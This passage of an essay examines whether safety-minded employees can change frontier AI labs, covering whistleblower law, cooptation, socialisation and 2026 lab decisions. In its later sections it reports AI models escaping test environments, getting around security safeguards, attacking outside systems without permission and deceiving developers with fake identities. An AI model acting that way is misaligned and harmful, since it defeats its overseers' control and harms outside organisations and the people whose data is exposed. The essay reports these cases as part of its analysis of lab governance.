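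Evidence from lawsuits probably overstates retaliation too. Someone who has lost her job has less to fear from suing than someone who still has one, so a dismissal may lead to a lawsuit she would not otherwise have brought. The accounts also come from people who want to win their cases, so some will have exaggerated. Their employers would no doubt describe the events differently.

The hotline data may make internal reporting look too successful, because most reports concern personnel matters that a company can often resolve cheaply. A company that deals well with a complaint about a rude supervisor may still ignore one about its most profitable product. Neither kind of sample gives a reliable estimate of how likely managers are to listen to an employee with a serious concern. Together, the samples suggest that she should normally try an internal route first, keep a dated copy of what she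 reported if she can do so legally, and decide in advance how long she will wait.

### Paying for information

The strongest evidence in this research concerns rewards. A whistleblower who wins under the False Claims Act typically receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Rewards are more likely in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. But healthcare also differs from other industries in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that rewards caused the difference.

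Dey and colleagues studied three decisions by federal appeals courts, made at different times, that increased the money or bargaining power whistleblowers could expect. Each decision applied only in the region its court covered, so the researchers compared the affected regions with the others before and after each one. The courts choose three judges at random for each case, so the timing and place of the changes should have had little to do with how much fraud local companies were committing.

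Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where rewards had increased. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and slightly more of the cases ended in a settlement, contrary to critics' expectation that rewards attract baseless claims. The share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall, although critics also expect employees to skip internal reporting in the hope of a payment.

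Whistleblowers could expect an average reward of about $140,000, equal to roughly 21 years of the estimated income loss. This average includes people who received nothing, so many whistleblowers still lost money. Legal protection without a reward may do less. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had led more employees to expose fraud, although their data ended only two years after the act passed.

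### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

For a long time, lab employees had to worry about contracts as well as retaliation. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its terms.

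In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

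### What California law protects

California met part of this request in September 2025, when the governor signed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Its whistleblower section (reproduced by FindLaw) bars labs from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

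Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send the employee a monthly update on their response to the report, and share all such reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter, except anyone the report accuses. This design is stronger than the hotlines Soltes tested, because a manager cannot easily suppress a report. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that companies could probably identify who wrote many of the reports, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

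Retaliation is often hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule helps only if the law protects the report, and it might well not protect one about child safety.

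The protections are narrower than the law's supporters had hoped. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics complained late amendments had weakened them. One amendment removed protections for contractors, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, although labs often hire contractors to test models for dangerous abilities. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a large developer, which by definition has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The threat of a lawsuit by the employee is probably a better deterrent.

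The law also covers only companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known companies above this threshold, and OpenAI as the only large developer. Others may have crossed it since, but a lab that builds equally capable models with less computing power could stay below it.

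### When the danger breaks no law

SB 53 makes some of a lab's promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who sees her lab skip a test the framework requires can report a violation of the law. Servicewomen had a similar legal advantage over nuns in Katzenstein's comparison. However, the lab writes the framework and can weaken it later if it publishes a justification. An employee who thinks the framework was too weak from the start has no violation to report.

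She then has to rely on the much narrower protection for reports of catastrophic risk, which covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could mean a large share of a lab's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The danger must also be specific and substantial, with a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The table applies these rules to five concerns that an employee of a large developer might have, assuming she works in California and has reasonable grounds for her belief.

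| Concern | Whom the law protects for telling the attorney general |
|---|---|
| The lab skipped a test that its framework requires | Any employee |
| The lab failed to tell the state that it had lost control of a model and someone was hurt | Any employee |
| A model could escape the lab's control and kill more than 50 people | Employees responsible for such risks |
| Criminals could direct a model to carry out an equally deadly cyberattack | Probably nobody |
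| The lab is improving its models faster than it is learning to control them | Probably nobody, without a more specific danger |

The fourth concern falls outside the definition, which covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The fifth is probably closest to what many safety-minded staff believe, and to the reasons some give when they resign publicly. It is a judgment about a company's whole direction, whereas whistleblower laws mostly deal with particular acts. SB 53 also does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

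A legally protected report may still achieve nothing. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a lab has broken no law. The state emergency office that receives labs' incident reports has no clear power to make them change their behaviour either. Someone who reports fraud against the government can at least expect officials to be able to recover the money if she is right.

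Rewards have the same problem. Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers part of the resulting penalty, possibly more than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays. But if a release is legal, there is no penalty to share. Even if a lab has broken the law, a typical reward might not tempt someone with millions of dollars in stock.

### Proposals in Congress

Federal law gives little protection to most AI employees who report dangers. It has long protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but protection for private employees generally depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger laws, give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have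 protected an employee who warned the government about this danger beforehand.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close much of this gap by extending the "substantial and specific danger" standard to people who work on AI. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025. Employees could warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

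Congress could also take protection away. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, which might have suspended parts of SB 53. By early December, according to the newsletter Transformer, none of the three main federal proposals on frontier AI would override stronger state laws, and none had passed. In late October, after OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers, twenty House Democrats asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*), but he had no legal duty to agree.

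The Senate bill would make it much safer for an employee to warn the government about a legal but dangerous release. But a whistleblower law does not give officials the power to block the release.

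## How institutions change the people who join them

The federal feminists and the forester Claude Ferguson kept their original aims, but researchers were looking for people like them. The researchers would have missed an official who joined an agency to change it and agreed with it ten years later.

An insider can also stop pressing for change even if her beliefs stay the same. She may not want to risk the power she has won, or she may be waiting for a better moment.

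### Cooptation at the Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, produce electricity and fertiliser, and revive farming in one of the poorest parts of the United States. Private power companies fought it in court, and its leaders needed local allies. They promised "grass-roots" democracy, which meant working through the valley's existing institutions. In his 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots*, Selznick argued that this policy also protected the agency, and he distinguished two kinds of cooptation.

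In *formal cooptation*, an organisation shares the appearance or the burden of power while keeping the power itself. The TVA worked through county associations of farmers, who helped run demonstration farms and hand out fertiliser. The farmers did much of the work and could feel that the programme was theirs, but officials still made the important decisions.

In *informal cooptation*, an organisation gives real power to outsiders who are strong enough to threaten it, usually without saying so. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) left its farm programme largely to the state agricultural colleges, whose county advisers had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. In return, the farm lobby defended the TVA in Washington.

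The colleges' allies then changed what the agency did. The TVA had planned to keep a wide strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership, but it cut back its purchases, which benefited private landowners. It also opposed another federal agency's local work to help poor tenant farmers. The allies defended the TVA, but they also gained a say in its policy.

None of this required anyone to change their mind. Harcourt Morgan, the director who oversaw the farm programme, had been president of the University of Tennessee, which ran one of the colleges, and he brought his views with him. Selznick may also have overstated the importance of the bargain with the farmers. *Power Plays*, a later history of the TVA's early years, puts more weight on conflicts within President Roosevelt's New Deal and on domination by some of the people involved.

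An AI lab that invites critics onto a council whose advice it can ignore has coopted them formally. If it cannot do without a group of safety researchers, it may have to give them real power, which may then make them reluctant to damage the lab. But the TVA's leaders protected their electricity programme by making concessions on farming, which mattered less to most of them. Safety-minded staff want a say in how fast a lab builds and releases models, which is its main business, so they should expect a much harder negotiation.

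### Doubters in the Johnson White House

Many American officials doubted the Vietnam War while they were helping to run it. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes what became of them. Thomson was one of the doubters, and had worked on East Asia at the State Department and then the White House between 1961 and 1966.

Thomson wrote that an official's most important asset was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections. The most ominous thing colleagues could whisper about him was that he was losing it. Objecting to a popular policy used some of it up, so officials gave way on one issue to be effective on a later one. Thomson called this the *effectiveness trap*. It also kept people from resigning, because an official who left gave up any chance, however small, of preventing something bad. Senior men with secure reputations kept quiet too.

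Each of these silences can be reasonable. They become a trap because there is nearly always a later issue that might matter more, so an official can save his influence for years and never use it. He can fall into this trap without changing his beliefs, at least at first.

Some doubters did speak, and their colleagues made them feel at home, which Thomson called the *domestication of dissenters*. When George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, began to express doubts, the others encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him to state his case from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, while the others felt good because they had given the opposing view a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he felt dignified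 and accepted when his boss called him his "favorite dove".

Colleagues can discount a dissenter without being hostile to her if she objects to almost everything. Suppose that one in ten of a lab's releases is dangerous, and that its safety lead objects to every dangerous release but also to eight of every nine safe ones. Only one in nine of her objections, or 11%, then concerns a dangerous release, which is barely more than the 10% her colleagues would have assumed without hearing from her. If she objected to only one of every nine safe releases, half of her objections would be right, and her colleagues would be foolish to ignore them. They have even less reason to heed an official devil's advocate, because they expect him to object whatever he thinks.

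By the same arithmetic, a dissenter can have an honest reason to object selectively, but someone caught in the effectiveness trap can use that reason as an excuse for staying silent. An outsider can't tell which is true from a single silence. They would need a longer record that includes some objections she was worse off for making.

The White House also used its doubters to calm the public. Officials thought doubters would be best at soothing critics, so one of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with the region since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations. He drafted replies to important critics and met delegations of angry Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

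Thomson could not show that louder dissent would have worked, and he allowed that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Still, Ball did not prevent escalation, as American troop numbers in Vietnam rose from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to about 385,000 at the end of 1966. The article is also one man's account, written after he had left and when the war was widely unpopular, and he had his own reasons to explain why he had stayed so long.

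In his view, the people in charge did change their beliefs, partly because they were exhausted. Many had been in their jobs for four to seven years, and tired people lost their imagination and their sense of what was possible. They also had a growing stake in being right. Taking part in a decision makes it harder to oppose the next one, because changing one's mind would mean repudiating all the earlier ones.

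### Who joins, and what the job does to them

Selection could explain why an institution's employees think differently from outsiders, but so could *socialisation*, meaning that the job changed them. Researchers can separate the two by questioning the same people before and after they start work.

In *Public Service Motivation and Employment Sector*, Kjeldsen and Jacobsen (2013) surveyed Danish physiotherapy students before they graduated and again after they had taken their first job. Public service motivation is the wish to help other people and society through one's work. Many earlier studies had found more of it among government employees than in private companies, but they mostly surveyed people who had been in their jobs for years. Danish physiotherapists work in both sectors in roughly equal numbers, and the government pays for much of the treatment in both, so the work is similar.

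The students' motivation did not predict whether they wanted a public job or got one. After they started work, it fell sharply in both sectors, but less among those in public jobs. The public employees ended up more motivated only because their motivation had fallen less. Researchers who surveyed only experienced staff would have seen this gap and might have concluded that public employers attracted motivated people or inspired their staff.

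Kjeldsen (2012), in *Dynamics of Public Service Motivation*, repeated the exercise with social workers, questioning them as final-year students in 2010 and as employees in 2011. Their compassion fell substantially, their commitment to the public interest hardly changed, and their wish to improve policy rose. One social worker had cared only about close contact with clients as a student, but a year later she was looking for projects that would improve the service as a whole.

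Kjeldsen's interviews show some of this happening. Seven of the social workers in public jobs told her that their colleagues and managers taught them right away not to use "the pity argument", which meant asking for help for clients because they felt sorry for them. Managers passed on this rule when teams discussed difficult cases at weekly staff meetings. One newcomer accepted it as a challenge and came to think that clients who could work should work. Another felt out of place at first because the manager treated every argument as pity, but both learned to make their case in other terms.

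A similar rule could arise at an AI lab without anyone intending to silence safety staff. The technology companies that Ali and colleagues studied expected numerical evidence, and a researcher who learns that she can win arguments only about risks that have been measured may stop raising the others. After a few years she may also stop thinking about them, though nobody has followed lab employees closely enough to find out.

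Kjeldsen interpreted the fall in motivation partly as a "reality shock", in which idealistic newcomers discover demanding clients, tight budgets and difficult computer systems. That label may be too dramatic, since *Reality shock revisited*, a study of newly qualified nurses, found it somewhat misleading as a description of how they started work. Kjeldsen's graduates were also not randomly assigned to public and private jobs, so differences between the two groups could have other causes. Students may also give unusually idealistic answers just before they graduate, in which case some of the fall would have happened in any job.

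The Danish studies show that a job can change what people care about within a year or two, even when they chose the work to help others. They also show that asking newcomers a single question can miss most of the change. A safety researcher might become less troubled by the thought of a catastrophe and more interested in improving her lab's testing. Her old friends might see this as absorption by the lab, even though her employer would call it maturity.

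### Whether owning shares changes opinions

Many lab employees own shares in their employer, as Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, and critics suspect that people can't think clearly about a company that is making them rich. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is hard to test because people who believe in a company are more likely to join it and keep its shares.

Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning financial assets to Jewish Israelis who had voted before. About six weeks before the March 2015 election, a lottery gave 1,036 of the 1,345 participants shares, or vouchers to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100 (the average daily wage was about $80). Most of the assets tracked the Israeli or Palestinian stock markets, or the shares of a bank or a telephone company. The other 309 participants got nothing and served as the comparison group.

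Participants with assets could trade up to a tenth of them each week, and lost that tenth if they did not enter a decision. Jha and Shayo sent them prices but no political messages, and asked about politics in separate surveys that seemed unrelated to the shares. When the study ended, they asked the 840 people who had accepted the assets what researchers could learn from it, and only one mentioned the election.

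In the comparison group, 36% voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace negotiations with the Palestinians, and 25% voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart them. Exposure to the stock market lowered the right-wing share by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the left-wing share by 4 to 6. A year later, it still had some effect on how people intended to vote.

Jha and Shayo concluded that shareholders voted as they did because of what they had learned, rather than to protect their investments. Progress toward peace tends to raise share prices, but about a third of those with assets had to exchange them for cash just before the election, and the effect on them was at least as strong. Participants also followed financial news more closely and expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy. This part of the analysis is less certain than the main result,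 because it compares smaller groups and relies more on what people said about their attitudes.

The experiment is good evidence that owning an asset can change someone's politics, even when the asset is worth about a day's pay. It is much weaker evidence about stock worth millions. Sums of $50 and $100 had almost the same effect, but the experiment did not test sums so large that a person's house and retirement depend on them. A direct financial motive too small to detect in the experiment could be powerful at a lab.

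Shareholders in an AI lab would also learn about different things. People who follow a national stock market learn about the whole economy, most of which suffers in a war, whereas people who follow a lab's value learn about its revenue, new models and competitors. A catastrophe would destroy the lab's shares as well, but they would see nothing about that in an ordinary week's news about the company's value. I can't prove this, but if attention works as it did in Israel, equity probably makes commercial success seem more important to staff even when they are not being greedy.

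Selling the shares, or promising to give the money away, might not restore an employee's earlier views, since the Israelis who had cashed out before the election still voted differently.

### What people say after leaving the labs

Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues at Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most detailed account of this kind of change by a former lab employee. The change it describes has little to do with money. It begins with the belief, which Zarkesh shared on joining, that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to do good. Anyone who believes this has an unselfish reason to keep Anthropic ahead, so a safety measure that might let a rival overtake it looks dangerous, and compromises look responsible.

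The letter traces this reasoning through the company's history. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that made models more capable at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and eventually it came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how much it took to justify any decision that risked falling behind.

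This argument depends on competitors being untrustworthy, since racing OpenAI would be harder to justify if its leaders were about as worried and well-meaning as Anthropic's. Zarkesh therefore thinks that Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its rivals, and that its employees have a personal incentive to do the same. They think of themselves as altruists, so they find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work might do harm. Their colleagues are intelligent, kind and biased in the same direction, which makes the bias hard to notice.

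Zarkesh noticed some of the conformity while working there and described the culture as a "hive mind", but did not realise then that distrust might be turning important partners into enemies, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter.

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. According to *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, Vesti.az's Russian-language summary of his letter, he thought people at Anthropic understood the dangers better than people at OpenAI did. He thought this understanding had trapped them, because they concluded that someone less responsible would build the technology if they did not. He also said that people in the industry who sounded calm in public had told him privately that they were afraid of what they were making.

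Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026. He wrote in a farewell post, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, that he had repeatedly seen in himself and in the organisation how hard it is to let values govern actions.

If these accounts are right, the main change in people absorbed by a lab is that they come to see the danger of AI as a reason to build it first. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI, according to Fortune (2026), so many people still worry while working there. Asking employees how likely a catastrophe is would therefore not show whether they had changed in this way.

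These three people resigned, but most of their colleagues did not. Zarkesh also had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists in the three months after leaving, and became more certain that leaving had been right. Those people may have supplied facts that Anthropic's employees lacked, but they may also have been another group of intelligent, well-meaning people who shared one another's biases.

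### When a changed mind is a better-informed one

Lab employees can reply that they have seen models, test results and internal arguments that outsiders have not, so it would be strange if they never changed their minds. If a critic calls every such change absorption, no evidence could disprove the accusation. Kjeldsen's social workers had learned something true when they found that some clients were demanding, and Jha and Shayo's shareholders may have come to understand the cost of conflict better.

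According to probability theory, a person's present estimate of a risk should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later. Suppose a researcher who is about to join a lab puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks there is an even chance that what she sees inside will lower her estimate to 10%. She should then think there is an even chance that it will raise her estimate to 30%. If she expects to be less worried on average after joining, she should be less worried now.

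If one recruit becomes less worried after joining, that proves little, since she may have learned something reassuring. The same change across a large group is more informative. If nearly all recruits became less worried, either they had all been wrong about something that the lab then showed them, or something other than evidence had changed their minds. In the first case, they should be able to say what they learned. If it is confidential, outside evaluators with access to the same material could say whether it changed their minds too, though evaluators who depend on the lab for their next contract would be a poor check.

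The timing of a change in opinion can also help show what caused it. If a researcher became more confident in the week a new test gave reassuring results, the test is a more plausible cause than it would be if her confidence had risen steadily with her seniority. Whether she keeps the new opinion after leaving the job is less informative than it seems, because people can keep a habit of thought as easily as a fact they learned there.

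It also matters whether an insider has changed her estimate of the danger or her standard for how much danger is acceptable. Better tests could reasonably lower her estimate from 20% to 10%, but they couldn't explain why she now accepts imposing a 5% risk of catastrophe on the public when she once thought 1% was too high. She might answer that a rival would otherwise impose a 10% risk. In that case her standard may not have changed, but her conclusion depends entirely on her beliefs about the rival.

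Working at a lab is a poor way to learn about its rivals. An Anthropic employee has privileged information about Anthropic, but she knows OpenAI largely through public reports, former OpenAI staff and the opinions of colleagues, many of whom chose Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. If her opinion of OpenAI has hardened since she joined, inside knowledge is probably not the reason. She could easily test that opinion by talking to people who work at OpenAI.

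These comparisons all need a record made before the person joined. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is one such record, though he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

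## Frontier lab decisions that staff appear to have changed

To reform a lab, an insider has to change what it does as well as keep her original aims. Safety-minded staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can point to several decisions from 2026 that matched what they wanted, and to the safety frameworks that the labs began to publish in 2023.

### Who wrote the first safety frameworks

Much of the thinking behind the frameworks came from ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Its head, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, and the group was part of a research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. ARC Evals proposed that a lab should say in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and put one of its co-founders, Sam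 McCandlish, in charge of it. OpenAI followed in December with a framework from a new team under the computer scientist Aleksander Madry, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

The labs would probably not have produced these policies without people who worried about catastrophic risks. But the policies required little of the labs at the time, because no model had yet reached the levels at which the expensive safeguards would apply, and the labs have since weakened some of their commitments. Governments were also pressing for similar policies. Before the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies. Staff and former staff clearly influenced the content of the policies, but it is less clear that they caused the labs to adopt them.

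### Why the labs listen to their researchers

AI specialists were already hard to replace during the Project Maven campaign, and the best have since become much more expensive. According to Curi, competition between the labs in 2025 pushed pay packages for a few researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some also negotiated favourable vesting schedules, which determine when employees fully own their shares. An employee who already owns most of her shares loses less by resigning.

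The labs also let researchers say more or less what they like about AI on the social network X. An objection to strategy that would stay internal at most companies can therefore reach reporters, rivals and possible recruits on the same day.

Researchers can even influence labs they decide not to join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

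Amodei has a motive to believe this, since he uses it to justify having a safety-minded company at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may praise a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic, in which case the other company would overestimate how much recruits care about it. The company might still adopt the practice, but it would have little reason to keep it after discovering the mistake.

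### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. It formed in 2025 to elect candidates who support the AI industry. It has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to building data centres, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

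Leading the Future said that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna would give it $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. In February 2026 it expected the second payment by the end of March. The money had not arrived by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan 2026), which draws on articles in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

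OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In an interview in May, Brockman said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, says that the company had given nothing to any super PAC and that no outside political group spoke for it. According to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the statement. Ten days after it was published, Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt terrible that Leading the Future had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more "at this time".

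This is the clearest of the 2026 cases. Staff objected to a donation, and the man who controlled the money mentioned its effect on them when he told them he would not repeat it. He did not announce the change publicly, so he was probably not trying to impress voters or the press. But he was writing to his critics, which gave him a reason to emphasise their feelings.

Brockman may have had other reasons. Before he sent the message, the payment was late and he had doubts about how the group spent its money. In July, OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Even the Guardrails Alliance credited his reversal to pressure from both inside and outside the company.

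The decision also cost OpenAI nothing, and it saved the Brockmans $25 million if they kept to it. The words "at this time" left them free to give again. In November Brockman and Altman published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which is some sign of a more lasting change. But Leading the Future had also received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it could continue without Brockman's money. The staff probably changed his decision without much affecting the elections.

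### Two state bills

Curi gives no dated request from staff for the Illinois transparency bill or the California auditing bill, so the claim that employees helped to win OpenAI's support depends on the employees' own account. OpenAI backed the California bill only at the last minute. Staff may finally have persuaded the company, or it may have realised that the bill was likely to pass anyway.

Sources close to the labs told Curi that companies now regard some regulation as inevitable and try to make the rules as favourable as possible, which gave Curi a reason to suspect the second explanation. A company can usually get more of what it wants from legislators if it supports their bill. The amendments OpenAI requested would therefore be better evidence of its motives than its endorsement. If safety-minded staff had persuaded the company, it would have had little reason to ask for weaker audits.

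The bills also differ in how much they might burden OpenAI. California's SB 53 already requires the company to publish a safety framework, so a similar duty in Illinois would add little. Independent audits could be much more burdensome, because an auditor might contradict what OpenAI says about its models.

Someone close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates. This person seems to regret the researchers' influence, so has no reason to flatter them. But officials who find a company difficult may blame its employees for its executives' decisions, and a White House official praised OpenAI as a partner.

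### The petition for a way to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a public statement by employees of several frontier labs. It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of progress. The statement had 1,134 signatures by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

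The petition was only partly a protest by rank-and-file staff, since the signatories included Amodei and two OpenAI leaders, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen. It contained no demands of the labs, so employees could sign it without accusing their employer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it from their official accounts, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report. Meta employees took more of a risk, because their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an objection to this kind of thinking on the same day, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed.

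Other events can explain why the labs endorsed the petition. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face a week earlier, and Hassabis had proposed a US-led international body about a week before that.

The petition may have mattered more because it let people see what others in the field thought. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A chief executive who wants to slow down may fear losing her best researchers to a faster rival. She has less to fear if hundreds of her own researchers, and many at the rival, have signed a request for the means to slow down. In September, Amodei used the petition's title in an essay that called for slower development. The petition probably made his proposal easier to defend, though his use of the title does not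 show that it changed his mind.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic clashed with senior American officials over military use of Claude. It refused to allow the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Curi reports that researchers then complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. She does not report what the researchers asked for or which terms changed as a result.

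Anthropic's executives had already taken this position in public, so their researchers may only have reinforced it. The researchers could still have made it harder for the executives to retreat, but that influence would leave no record. Curi argues more broadly that any deal the labs make with the government or with one another will have to satisfy their top scientists. That is plausible after Project Maven, but a general claim about the labs is weak evidence about this negotiation.

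### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision earlier that day. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was more willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

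OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 cost it more than the other decisions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came a day before the company's developer conference and that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson thinks many people in the industry are sincerely worried, and points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Both points count against the suspicion, which some people will have, that a company calls its model dangerous to make it sound powerful.

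Safety staff probably had a large part in the decision, through their ordinary work rather than a campaign. Someone had to design tests that could detect deception and report the results to people who could cancel the release. How much credit the staff deserve depends on when OpenAI set the standard for passing. If it did so before testing the model, managers would have had to break their own rule to release it. If it did so after seeing the results, recent events may have influenced managers more than the staff did.

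OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had repeatedly targeted outside organisations and had gained access to Australian government medical data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

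The standard may not have been very high. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already available to customers. In simulations, that model had made fake identities to deceive software developers, put malicious code into public projects, and attacked without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Bengio argues that safety work at the labs does not slow the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. OpenAI did put safety ahead of shipping GPT-6.1 Astra, but it said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults, so the cancellation slowed the race only briefly.

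### Anthropic's outside evaluators

In September, Amodei announced that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its own employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators are supposed to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. They had started work by the end of November.

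Anthropic had also invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. A lab that allows this risks having outsiders find something embarrassing. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. The result was alarming for anyone who wanted AI development to slow down. Investors may have seen it more favorably, and Anthropic sold shares to the public about two weeks later.

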